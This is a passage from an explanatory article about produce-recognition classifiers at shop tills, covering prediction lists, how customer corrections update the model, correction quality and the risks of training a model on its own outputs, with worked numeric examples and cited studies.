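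The till could require a choice from the listed products or add a button for "other". Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared these two designs in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, with 2,751 people who made 194,407 choices about images from 16 categories. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8%. People were consistently more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose "other", apparently because they too often rejected lists that contained the right answer.

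Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also showed people the same images with lists of different lengths. When the list included the right label, people did better with shorter lists on all but the easiest images. This is better evidence on the effect of list length than Zhang and colleagues' results, in which the longer lists belonged to different images than the shorter ones.

If people must choose from a list, they will be wrong whenever the right label is missing. If the shop's lists contain the right product for 40% of cut items, customers can't be right more than 40% of the time, even if they all know what is in the tray. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study this kind of harm, in which a list causes an error that the person would not have made alone. Their method keeps the frequency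 of this harm below a chosen limit, but they found that reducing the harm can also reduce average accuracy.

Conformal lists may not be the best lists to show people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that in many cases no conformal method can produce the lists that would make people most accurate. According to *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), lists built directly to raise human accuracy have beaten standard conformal ones in tests. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) questions whether lists have any clear advantage over well-calibrated probabilities. A customer who sees a list with "tomato" and "red pepper" on it can't tell whether the classifier gave them 50% and 46% or 80% and 16%.

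In all of these experiments, people saw only a picture, as the classifier did. A customer at the scale has the item in hand and usually remembers which crate it came from, so the case for requiring a choice from a list is much weaker in the shop. A short list can save the customer from searching through 40 names, but it should have an "other" button in case the right name is missing, for example when the classifier mistakes a tray of diced turnip for potato.

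## How does a user's correction change the classifier?

A customer puts a yellow tomato on the scale and the display shows "lemon". She taps "other" and picks "tomato", so the till charges the right price. Whether the display shows "lemon" again for the next yellow tomato depends on what the shop's software does with her correction.

| What changes | What the software computes | When it takes effect | Which photographs it affects | What it can break |
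|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sale only | Nothing, it replaces one label | At once | No others | Nothing |
| A stored example | One feature vector, kept with its label | Next weighing | Those with similar feature vectors | Look-alikes of another class |
| A class average | A new mean of the feature vectors | Next weighing | The whole class, but only slightly | Typical members, if the average moves far |
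| The weights | Training steps that lower the loss | When training ends | Potentially all | Potentially any class |
| The prompt | Nothing in advance, the model rereads the example every time | Next request | Depends on the model | Some ordinary images |
| The label set | New weights, a new average or a new description | At once or after training | Potentially all | Classes that resemble the new one |

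*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews correction in segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. It distinguishes corrections that improve the image on the screen from those that train a model for later images. A user often can't tell which kind they are making. Even a change to the model's weights may be temporary. For example, a system called BIFSeg adjusts its network to a user's scribbles, but only to segment the current image. A shop that wants a better classifier should therefore ask its supplier how much of a correction is kept for the next customer.

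### One yellow tomato and one lemon

Suppose the classifier describes each photograph by two features, redness and roundness, which run from 0 to 1. It keeps an average for each class and gives a new photograph the label of the nearest average. The tomato average, from nine photographs of red tomatoes, is (0.9, 0.9), and the lemon average is (0.15, 0.75). The customer's yellow tomato is at (0.2, 0.9). Its distance is

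√((0.2 − 0.9)² + (0.9 − 0.9)²) = 0.70

from the tomato average, and by the same formula 0.16 from the lemon average, so the classifier answers "lemon".

The software could add the corrected photograph to the tomato average. The average redness becomes (9 × 0.9 + 0.2)/10 = 0.83, so the tomato average moves only to (0.83, 0.9). The next yellow tomato, at (0.25, 0.88), is 0.58 from the tomato average but 0.16 from the lemon average, so the classifier gets it wrong too.

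If every corrected tomato were at (0.2, 0.9), the classifier would need 21 corrections to get this second tomato right. By then the tomato average would be (0.41, 0.9), which matches neither red nor yellow tomatoes. Suppose the shop also sells red peppers, with an average of (0.85, 0.6). An ordinary red tomato at (0.9, 0.9) would then be 0.49 from the tomato average and 0.30 from the pepper average, so the classifier would call it a pepper. It would start making this error after seven corrections, long before it got the second tomato right.

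Alternatively, the software could store the yellow tomato as a separate example and compare new photographs with it as well as with the averages. The second yellow tomato is 0.05 from the stored one, so a single correction is enough to classify it correctly. But a lemon at (0.18, 0.84), rounder than most, is 0.06 from the stored tomato and 0.09 from the lemon average. The classifier labeled this lemon correctly before the correction and now labels it a tomato.

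The comparison puts lemons at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a single average represents all of them, including those far from it. If a customer corrects the round lemon and the software stores that example too, the classifier gets the lemon right again. It also still gets the second yellow tomato right, because that tomato is 0.05 from the stored tomato and 0.08 from the stored lemon. Stored examples therefore work best when they come from both sides of a boundary between classes. Once the shop has several yellow tomatoes, it could also give them their own average, which would depend less on any one photograph.

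A real feature vector may also reflect the stalk or skin texture. Yellow tomatoes and lemons may then be further apart than they are here, unless the network relies heavily on colour.

### Recognisers taught by blind users

Some recognisers depend on users' examples from the start. A blind person may want a phone to find her own keys, which a general classifier can't tell from anyone else's. *ORBIT* (Massiceti et al., 2021) collected videos for developing such "teachable object recognisers". People who are blind or have low vision filmed their belongings with their own phones. Its benchmark tests few-shot recognition, which means learning a new object from a handful of examples. Class averages and stored examples suit this task because they don't require further training of the network.

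Some of the videos show an object alone and others show it among other objects, so researchers can test whether a recogniser trained on videos of a wallet on an empty table also recognises it on a crowded one. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 of the videos, from 51 participants, with a median length of about 20 seconds. They show everyday objects such as TV remotes and assistive ones such as Braille displays and white canes.

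Someone who can't see the screen can't easily check whether the object is in the frame or in focus, so framing and focus vary in the videos they record. Massiceti and colleagues wanted this variation because earlier few-shot collections consisted largely of curated images. A recogniser taught with these videos learns from the kind of image it will have to classify in use.

An *ORBIT* user films a chosen object before the recogniser has made any mistake, but the shop's customers supply corrections only after an error. The shop's stored examples will therefore be mostly odd specimens, and it needs ordinary lemons from another source to balance them.

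### Adding to a memory bank

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) measures what stored examples can achieve in factory defect detection, where the only answers are "normal" and "defective". It uses PatchCore, which divides a photograph into a grid of 28 by 28 patches and computes a feature vector for each. A memory bank holds patches from flawless products. For a new photograph, the program computes each patch's average distance to the nine nearest patches in the bank. The largest of these averages is the photograph's score, and a score above a threshold means "defective".

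When an inspector marks a false alarm as normal, the program adds patches from that photograph to the bank. The network's weights stay the same, and the correction applies as soon as the program has updated the bank.

Abbas and colleagues simulated the inspectors with the correct labels from MVTec AD, a standard collection of 5,354 images in 15 categories, so every correction was right. They therefore describe their results as an upper bound.

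The experiment started with a bank built from ten normal photographs per category and allowed up to 90 corrections. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the 11 categories with a sizeable gap between the starting bank and one built from the full training set, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. The corrections significantly improved performance in 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed it in none. The table shows five of the categories.

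| Category | Ten photographs | Ten photographs plus corrections | Full training set, no corrections | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 12 |
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 44 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | 90 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |

For toothbrushes and metal nuts, the classifier scored higher with ten training photographs and corrections than with the full training set and no corrections. Using the full training set with corrections raised the scores further, to 0.927 for toothbrushes and 0.989 for metal nuts, so the additional photographs still helped.

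#### The novelty gate

Corrections were riskier when the bank already contained patches from the full training set. Adding all 784 patches of each false alarm lowered AUROC in six categories, significantly in four. Most of the new patches duplicated patches already in the bank, and the extra patches disrupted decisions that had been correct.

Abbas and colleagues therefore added a novelty gate, with which the program adds a patch only if its distance to the nearest patch in the bank exceeds a limit. The limit is the median of this distance over the normal patches in the images available for correction, and it is set once, before any corrections. With the gate, a correction added an average of 65 patches for tiles and 271 for metal nuts. Five of the six categories were no longer significantly worse than before correction. For pills, a loss of 0.023 became a gain of 0.007. The gain for toothbrushes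 shrank from 0.146 to 0.101, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

The remaining failure was "grid", a category of texture photographs. Its AUROC fell by 0.047 without the gate and by 0.031 with it. The program added 230 patches per correction, so it found plenty that were new to the bank, but adding them made the detector worse. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a shortage of normal examples does not explain the errors on grids, but they don't find the cause. They also point to defects that no single patch can show, such as two swapped cables that each look normal.

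The harm appeared only in tests on photographs that had never received corrections. After a correction, the bank contains patches from the corrected photograph, so the program gives that photograph a low score. In every category that got worse, results on the corrected photographs kept improving. A shop that rechecks its classifier only on corrected photographs could miss the same harm.

Corrections of missed defects did not help. When the program removed the patches that made a defective toothbrush look normal, AUROC fell by 0.013. Adding a second bank to store defects lowered AUROC by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws. All the successful corrections added examples of normal products.

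This limits what the greengrocer can conclude from the study, because the shop's classifier must choose among 40 products for every photograph. In the two-feature example, a novelty gate would accept the yellow tomato because it is far from the tomato average. The gate would not check whether the tomato is close to any lemons, so it would not prevent the error on the round lemon. The shop could add its own check by running the classifier on labelled photographs of lemons before and after storing the tomato.

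### Retraining the weights

Crayons, an early interactive system, retrained its classifier after each round of corrections. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presents it as a way for designers without any knowledge of machine learning to build classifiers that pick out, say, skin or a laser spot. The user painted a few pixels as "skin" and a few as "background". The program trained a classifier on them, coloured the whole image to show how it had been classified, and let the user paint over the mistakes.

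Training had to finish within one to three seconds, so Fails and Olsen chose decision trees, which classify a pixel through a series of threshold tests. About 175 features described the colour of each pixel and its surroundings. To save time, their program, Crayons, looked for each feature's threshold only among the middle fifth of its values. Five users trained classifiers until the classifiers matched a hand-labelled reference on 98% of pixels. This took 39 seconds on average for a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. Users who painted little between rounds of correction often finished sooner than those who painted a lot. The features could not distinguish shapes, so Crayons would have been a poor tool for separating yellow tomatoes from lemons.

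*Interactive machine learning* (2003) also describes Crayons and evaluates two training algorithms. Sporring summarises an experiment in which ten people used Crayons with a fast algorithm and with a slower one that generalised better. They needed more than ten minutes with the fast algorithm and three to four with the slower one, presumably because each correction fixed enough additional area of the image to make up for the longer wait.

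Crayons grew a new decision tree in each round. With a neural network, developers usually continue training from the existing weights, which is called fine-tuning. Correcting the model's output can reduce the number of examples people have to label by hand for this. In a study of Cellpose 2.0, a program that outlines cells, one annotator corrected the model's outlines and the program retrained before showing the next image. According to Sporring, the annotator drew 167 objects by hand for one kind of image, compared with 663 without this loop. The model in the loop had also been pretrained, so retraining doesn't explain the whole reduction.

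#### What fine-tuning can erase

To see how fine-tuning on one correction affects other products, take the two features again. Suppose that the score for "tomato" minus the score for "lemon" is

8 × redness + 2 × roundness − 5

Softmax then gives the red tomato at (0.9, 0.9) a 98% probability of being a tomato and the customer's yellow one 17%. Let p be this probability for the yellow tomato. With a learning rate of 1, each training step adds (1 − p) times the tomato's redness to the redness weight, (1 − p) times its roundness to the roundness weight, and (1 − p) to the constant. The first step adds 0.17, 0.75 and 0.83 respectively. The yellow tomato isn't very red, so training mostly increases the roundness weight and the constant. Lemons are fairly round too, so their tomato scores also rise.

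| | Before | After three steps on the yellow tomato | After three steps on the yellow tomato and an average lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow tomato, probability of "tomato" | 17% | 81% | 62% |
| Average lemon, probability of "lemon" | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Three training steps on the yellow tomato correct its label, but the classifier now labels an average lemon as a tomato. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Changing the early layers of a deep network alters the feature vectors of all photographs, so the classifier may also mislabel products that look nothing like tomatoes. Stored examples and class averages also go out of date, so the software has to recompute them from the original photographs.

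The last column shows the effect of replay, which mixes old photographs into the new training. In each step, the lemon partly reverses the change that the yellow tomato makes to the weights. The classifier ends up labeling both correctly, though it is less sure of the yellow tomato than it was without replay.

A shop could keep 50 ordinary photographs of each of its 40 products and mix some of these 2,000 into every round of fine-tuning. A shop that bought only the finished model may have to take these photographs itself. Replay does little for appearances missing from the photographs, such as green lemons. Sporring notes that research on replay mostly uses benchmarks in which the task changes over time, whereas a corrected classifier's task stays the same. The shop would have to test how many old photographs it needs.

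#### Copying a correction to similar images

Fine-tuning on one photograph may also generalise too little. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets people correct regions a segmentation model has mislabelled, such as a blue building labelled as sky. The software fine-tunes the model on the corrections and copies each one to up to five similar regions in other images. In a test where the training data linked blue with sky, the method reduced errors on blue buildings by 41%. Shaeri and colleagues report that without the copying, corrections did not generalise beyond the original image.

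They allowed automatic copying only if the similarity was at least 0.85 and both the colours and the network's features matched. Other matches could go to a person for confirmation. The shop would need similar precautions, because if its software copied "tomato" to every saved photograph that resembled the yellow tomato, it would probably relabel some lemons as tomatoes.

### Adding a corrector or a new label

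Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a second, smaller model that overrides some of its labels. This corrector takes the classifier's internal features for each photograph as input. The simplest version only checks whether the photograph looks familiar. If so, it keeps the classifier's label, and if not, it assigns a new class.

Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, define measures for the good and the damage that a corrector does to each class:

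retention = answers right before and after / answers right before

harm = 1 − retention

gain = answers wrong before and right after / answers wrong before

Gain and harm are easy to misread because gain is a share of the classifier's errors and harm is a share of its right answers. Suppose the shop's classifier gets 970 of 1,000 weighings right, and a corrector has a gain of 50% and a harm of 3%. The corrector fixes 15 of the 30 errors but spoils about 29 of the 970 right answers, so the shop ends up with about 44 errors instead of 30.

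Lebedev and colleagues tested correctors on 15,339 photographs of faces showing seven emotions. They trained a network on six of the emotions, then trained a corrector on 3,835 further photographs that included the seventh, and repeated this with each emotion left out in turn. The corrector used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. In the table, gain refers to the omitted emotion, and the last column shows the other emotion whose classification the corrector harmed most.

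| Omitted emotion | Gain | Accuracy of a network trained on all seven | Greatest harm to another emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 81% | 90% | 12.4% (sadness) |
| Neutral | 59% | 90% | 11.9% (sadness) |
| Surprise | 52% | 78% | 10.2% (fear) |
| Disgust | 48% | 74% | 2.3% (fear) |
| Sadness | 24% | 78% | 4.3% (neutral) |
| Fear | 24% | 43% | 0.5% (anger) |
| Anger | 20% | 67% | 2.3% (fear) |

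The corrector for happiness recovered about 1,200 of the 1,506 happy faces in the test set. It also labelled roughly 220 other faces as happy, some of which the network had already misclassified. For sadness and anger, correction restored less than a third of the accuracy that full training would have given.

The number of examples explains only part of these differences. The corrector learned from 1,477 photographs of happy faces and only 101 of frightened ones, but it did better on disgust, with 208 photographs, than on sadness, with 616. These examples came from a random split of a labelled collection. Users correct only the errors they notice, so their corrections would be a less balanced sample.

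The shop's list already has the right label for a yellow tomato but has none for the pomelo, so the shop can also add a new label. An emotion omitted from a classifier's labels is like the pomelo. A classifier that uses class averages can start the new class from a single photograph.

A new label can affect products that nobody corrected. Suppose a photograph of a grapefruit gets a score of 4 for "grapefruit" and 2 for "orange", which gives "grapefruit" a probability of 88% if no other label scores well. If the new label "pomelo" gets a score of 3.5, that probability falls to 57%. The answer is still right, but if the till's confidence threshold is 80%, the probability is now too low and a person has to check an ordinary grapefruit.

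### Putting corrections in the prompt

A shop that rents a multimodal language model can begin each prompt with several photographs with their corrected labels, followed by the photograph to identify. Researchers call this in-context learning. A correction takes effect with the next prompt and stops working when the shop leaves it out.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when an image contradicts what a model learned in training. Their main test used 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones, such as a three-legged peacock or an animal in an unnatural colour. The five tasks were to count an animal's legs, name its colour, name the shape of a traffic sign, say which way an object faces, and say where one object is relative to another.

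With 16 examples in the prompt, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples seem to have taught the model more than the answer format, since learning the format alone should have helped about equally on both kinds of image. The table shows the changes on the colour task for four sizes of the model.

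| Parameters | Altered colours | Ordinary colours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |
| 8 billion | +6.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 32 billion | +15.3 points | −3.8 points |
| 235 billion | +18.9 points | +2.3 points |

Examples helped the larger models much more on altered colours. They can also do some harm, most clearly in counting. The two largest models gained about 30 points on animals with the wrong number of legs but lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals.

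Wang and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt shifted the models' attention from image patches that encoded the animal's identity, such as "peacock", to those that encoded its legs. Blocking the identity patches in the 32-billion-parameter model, without giving it examples, raised accuracy by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 points on colour. Blocking the same number of random patches was less effective. These results support their explanation that the models could already detect the right answer in the image but relied too much on prior knowledge.

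Examples did not reliably help with tasks the models were weak at. When the models had to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, examples improved some counts and made others worse. Similarly, an example of diced turnip may not help a model that can't tell turnip flesh from potato flesh.

In the colour task, the model had to give the colour of an animal, whereas at the till it has to name a fruit, so the gains may not carry over to yellow tomatoes. The researchers also balanced the answers in their examples where possible and mixed altered images with ordinary ones. A shop that put only its latest corrections in the prompt might include five yellow tomatoes and no lemons, which could make the model more likely to answer "tomato" for any yellow fruit.

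Each example also makes the request longer and slower, and uses more memory. The shop can't send all its corrections each time, so its software would have to choose a few, perhaps the saved photographs most similar to the new one. For a yellow fruit, the examples should include confirmed lemons as well as corrected tomatoes.

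## When do corrections lower the error rate, and when do they raise it?

Customer corrections can make a classifier worse, because some replace a right label with a wrong one. Suppose the shop weighs 1,000 items in a week and the classifier mislabels 153 of them, the 15.3% error rate calculated earlier. Customers fix 60% of the errors, or 92. They also change 5% of the 847 correct labels, or 42, to wrong ones. That makes 134 corrections, 31% of which are wrong.

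With the corrections, the till still charges for the wrong product less often, 103 times instead of 153, because 61 of the original errors remain and customers add 42 new ones. But nearly a third of the 134 corrections are wrong, so a classifier that learns from them is trained on many wrong labels.

Let e be the classifier's error rate, c the share of errors that customers fix, and o the share of right answers that they spoil. Corrections reduce the number of wrong prices only if

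c · e > o · (1 − e)

If customers fix 60% of the classifier's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct results, their corrections lower the error rate only when the classifier's own error rate is above 7.7%. If the classifier improved to an error rate of 5.9%, the same customers would fix 35 errors in 1,000 weighings but add 47, so their corrections would raise the error rate.

The same applies to groups of produce. The table splits the week's counts into the groups used earlier, on the assumption that customers behave the same way in each. The counts are rounded so that they add up.

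| Group | Items | Errors | Fixed | Spoiled | Share of corrections that are wrong | Errors among uncorrected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 28 | 17 | 33 | 66% | 11 of 650 (2%) |
| Cut | 200 | 80 | 48 | 6 | 11% | 32 of 146 (22%) |
| Unusual colour | 100 | 45 | 27 | 3 | 10% | 18 of 70 (26%) |
| All | 1,000 | 153 | 92 | 42 | 31% | 61 of 866 (7%) |

Customers' corrections are mostly right for cut and unusually coloured produce, because the classifier makes so many errors on these items. For ordinary produce, two in three corrections are wrong.

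### Noticing, knowing, bothering and being honest

An error leads to a useful correction only if the customer notices it, knows the product's name, bothers to enter it, and is honest. If 85% of customers notice, 90% of those know the name, 85% of those bother to enter it, and 92% of those are honest, the shop gets a useful correction for about 60% of errors, even though no single step loses more than 15%.

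These shares depend on the product and its price. A customer who sees "lemon" for her yellow tomato will probably notice and know the right name, but she may not know whether her small tomatoes count as "cherry" or "vine". She also has a reason to correct the "lemon" label if lemons cost more than tomatoes, and to leave it if they cost less. The shop would then receive many corrections of errors that overcharge customers and few of errors that undercharge them.

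Some customers replace a correct answer with a wrong one because they tap the wrong picture, mistake a swede for a turnip, or deliberately choose a cheaper product. Honest mistakes are spread over many labels, but dishonest choices are concentrated on a few cheap products, so a classifier can learn the dishonest choices as a pattern.

### Second opinions, experts and track records

The shop could check corrections before using them for training. Suppose a member of staff names the product in each of the 134 saved photographs without seeing the customer's label, and the shop keeps a correction only if the two names match. If this keeps 90% of the right corrections and 10% of the wrong ones, 83 right and 4 wrong corrections remain, and the share of wrong labels falls from 31% to 5%. At ten seconds each, the checks take about 22 minutes a week. The nine right corrections lost are probably for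 hard-to-recognise photographs, such as those of diced turnip, which are the most useful for training. Checking at the scale, with the item in hand, would keep most of these but make the customer wait.

The shop could wait until two customers have made the same correction to similar photographs, which would take no staff time. This removes most slips of the finger, but not mistakes or ways of cheating that many customers share. It also delays learning about rare products, which may not come up twice in a month.

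Pl@ntNet, an app that identifies plants from photographs, has to combine votes on a far larger scale. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, describe how it gives more weight to users with a good record. They tested the method on about 6.7 million plant records from south-western Europe, with votes from 823,251 users. It works in rounds:

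1. Every user starts with a weight of about 0.74.
2. For each record, the program adds up the weights behind each proposed species and picks the species with the largest total.
3. The record becomes valid for training if that total is at least 2 and makes up at least 70% of all the weight on the record.
4. The program counts the species that each user has identified correctly, judged by the current labels. Species in a user's own records count fully, and species the user has only voted on in other people's records count one-tenth.
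5. It calculates new weights from these counts and repeats the process until the labels settle.

For a user with n correctly identified species, the weight is

w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

Two newcomers who agree can't validate a record, but three can, because their weights add up to 2.2. A user with eight species has a weight of about 2.05 and can validate a record alone. A user with 100 species has a weight of about 8.2, as much as 11 newcomers combined.

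Lefort and colleagues compared the results with the votes of 98 botanical experts on 26,811 records. Pl@ntNet's method agreed with the experts on 99% of the records, and a simple majority vote agreed on 97%. A rule that requires at least two votes and two-thirds agreement, which the nature website iNaturalist uses as part of its system, scored 60%. This understates the rule's accuracy, because records without an accepted label count as wrong and only 64% of the records had two or more votes. The rule's main drawback is that it kept only 23% of the whole collection.

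The 97% and 99% figures are probably too high, because the experts' own votes seem to have been counted and about a third of the records had no other votes. The 1,263 records on which users disagreed are a harder test. On these, Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90% of the species that the experts had named, compared with 71% for the majority vote and 41% for the two-thirds rule.

A system can weight a user's corrections by track record only if it has a record of that user's earlier corrections. In the Pl@ntNet data, 310,564 users had voted only once. Nearly all of a greengrocer's customers are anonymous, so the shop could give weights to its staff or to customers with a loyalty card, but most corrections would come from people it knows nothing about.

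Clear instructions may help more than another round of checking. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared four annotation companies and an online marketplace, using 57,648 images on which 924 people had outlined objects. Better instructions improved the outlines substantially, while the companies' internal checks improved them marginally or not at all. Outlining objects differs from naming vegetables, but the shop can easily add an on-screen instruction such as "Choose tomato for sliced tomatoes too".

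### Silence is not agreement

If a customer pays without changing the label, the shop might record the label as confirmed. In the invented week, 7% of all such confirmations would be wrong, and 22% of those for cut produce. The real figures could be much higher, because people accept many wrong suggestions even when asked to check them.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 people with no special training whether a classifier had correctly named the species of birds in photographs. About half of the names were wrong. One group also saw five example photographs of the suggested species and rejected only 22% of the wrong names, presumably because the examples looked so much like the bird being judged. The other group saw one example from each of the classifier's five most probable species. They rejected 49% of the wrong names, but also 20% of the right ones, compared with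 9% in the first group.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the contrasting examples raised people's accuracy from 55% to 65%. That gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If people in the shop behaved like those in the study, then in a week with 153 errors among 1,000 labels, the contrasting examples would lead them to reject 75 wrong labels instead of 34, but also 171 right labels instead of 76. They would judge 751 labels correctly, compared with 805 without the examples. By this arithmetic, contrasting examples help only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. They would suit cut produce, which has an error rate of 40%, but not ordinary produce. Customers know vegetables far better than most people know terns, so the shop can expect them to catch more errors than the bird study suggests.

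*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes people correct a suggestion. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors, but told participants on screen that the figures came from an AI. When participants rejected a figure, half of them had to type in the right one, and the other half only had to mark it as incorrect.

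Participants who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer right figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a gap that disappeared after accounting for who the participants were). Because the extra effort discouraged both good and bad corrections, a shop that makes correcting easier should expect more of both.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell of the table, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. A lemon label on a tomato is like a wrong digit because anyone can see it, while confusing two varieties with different prices is more like an error that requires knowing the rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small.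 Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did.

Experts accept wrong suggestions too. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), specialists who labelled medical texts accepted a median of about 20% of the wrong labels that a program suggested, with individual rates from 8% to 58%. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) also reports complaints from practitioners that annotators trusted automatic labels too much.

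*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found no sign that annotators grew less careful as they got used to suggestions. The share of suggestions they accepted went from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. These steady rates are evidence against growing trust, but they don't show how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

All of these people had the job of checking, whereas a customer at the scale wants to pay and leave. At most tills, the easiest way to do that is to accept whatever the display shows. A button labelled "Yes, tomato" would give slightly better evidence that the classifier was right than the lack of a correction does, though people soon press such buttons out of habit.

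### Volunteered corrections and requested labels

Instead of waiting for corrections, the software can choose photographs for a person to label, which is called active learning. It usually picks the photographs the classifier is least certain about, because their labels should improve the classifier the most. In the earlier confidence threshold example, 59 of the 200 items that the till sent to a person (30%) had wrong labels, compared with 8.3% of all the items. Checking uncertain items therefore finds errors much faster than checking items at random.

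The classifier made the other 24 errors in that example with high confidence, and 18 of them were on cut produce. Active learning of this kind never selects such errors for labeling. If the classifier labels a yellow tomato as a lemon with 97% confidence, only a volunteered correction will reveal the mistake. Customers don't know the classifier's confidence, so they can report high-confidence errors as well as low-confidence ones.

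Requested labels have other advantages. The shop can choose a trained member of staff to answer. It also learns when the classifier was right, and these confirmations supply examples of ordinary lemons, which volunteered corrections leave out.

In machine teaching, a person picks examples with the learner in mind. Sporring notes that with corrections, the software may choose which image to show while the person chooses what to mark. The software can use the person's choice to infer what the classifier most needs to learn, but the benefit can disappear if people choose for reasons other than the ones the software assumes, as when a customer corrects only overpriced labels.

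There is little direct evidence on which approach gives better results for the same effort. Sporring describes a test of RootPainter, a program that learns to mark regions of an image from a user's corrections. Two annotators spent equal time correcting the program's output and marking images in full. The model trained on corrections accounted for 80% of the variation in measurements on new images, and the other model for 75%, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Both annotators were co-authors of the study, and they always did the corrections first. The test also did not compare corrections with active learning.

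A shop can combine approaches by asking staff about uncertain items, accepting customers' corrections after checking them, and adding a few random items that neither method would select.

### When a classifier learns from its own answers

If the shop assumes that users agree with every label they don't correct, most of its new training labels come from the classifier itself. This creates a feedback loop, in which the classifier is retrained on its own outputs.

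In the earlier example of identical white cubes, with 60 trays of potato and 40 of turnip, a classifier could do no better than answer "potato" every time. Suppose staff correctly label a fifth of the new trays and the shop uses the classifier's answers as labels for the rest. Turnip then makes up only 8% of the new labels instead of 40%. The next classifier, trained on these labels, learns that white cubes are hardly ever turnip, and it may apply this even to trays where a strip of skin would have identified the vegetable.

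A classifier that randomly answered "potato" for 60% of the trays and "turnip" for the other 40% would keep the proportions right, but it would be wrong 48% of the time instead of 40%. The more accurate classifier is therefore riskier to learn from, because its answers get the proportions wrong.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop stays stable. In each round, the collection gains m images with labels from people and k images with labels from the current model, and the developers train a new model on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto track one statistic of the model's answers, such as the share that are "potato". Suppose that each newly trained model differs from its training data by at most δ on this statistic. Then its distance from the truth never exceeds

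(m + k)/m · δ

however many rounds follow. The reason is easiest to see once the loop has settled down. Let D be the model's distance from the truth. The labels from people are right on average, and the model's labels are off by D, so the mixture is off by kD/(m + k). Training adds at most δ, which gives D = kD/(m + k) + δ. Solving for D gives the formula.

If δ is one percentage point and people label half of the new images, the share of "potato" answers can drift by at most two points. That limit rises to about 7.5 points if people label 134 of every 1,000 images, and there is no limit if they label none.

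The result holds under three conditions. First, people must keep adding labels that are correct on average, for images drawn from the same source as the rest. Second, the kinds of image must stay the same. Third, the model must reproduce the proportions in its training data to within δ whatever the labels are, and δ must not grow as the collection grows. The shop's 134 corrections fail the first condition because customers choose which items to correct, and many of their corrections are wrong. New varieties and trays of cut vegetables violate the second. A random sample labelled by staff would meet the first condition but not the second.

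Taori and Hashimoto also ran the loop in experiments, one of which used small synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. They started with 50,000 images and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share of "dog" answers rose by 0.8 percentage points, and when it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3. Accuracy still improved, by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the collection had grown tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise in "dog" answers.

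The loop did more harm in a collection of photographs of people doing activities such as cooking. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled most of the new images and 95% when it labelled half. Here δ was about 20 points from the start, so the formula's limit on drift was 40 points or more, which was too high to be useful. Before the shop lets its classifier label anything for training, it can estimate its own δ by comparing the mix of products the classifier predicts on a labelled sample with the true mix.

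Lefort and colleagues met the same problem in Pl@ntNet when they tried counting the plant classifier as one more voter. It identified so many species that its weight soon exceeded any person's, and the next classifier would have learned mostly from the previous one's answers. They call this a "dangerous feedback loop". They then gave the classifier a fixed weight of 1.7, just under the 2 needed to validate a record alone, so that its vote could count against beginners' votes but could not confirm a label without a person's support.

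The results were best when the classifier voted only if its confidence was at least 70%. Lefort and colleagues still advise against using this version as it stands, because on records that people disagreed about, the classifier's most confident answers were wrong more often than its confidence implied. A shop that let its classifier confirm labels only when it was confident would have the same problem with yellow tomatoes.

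### What happened in shops and kitchens

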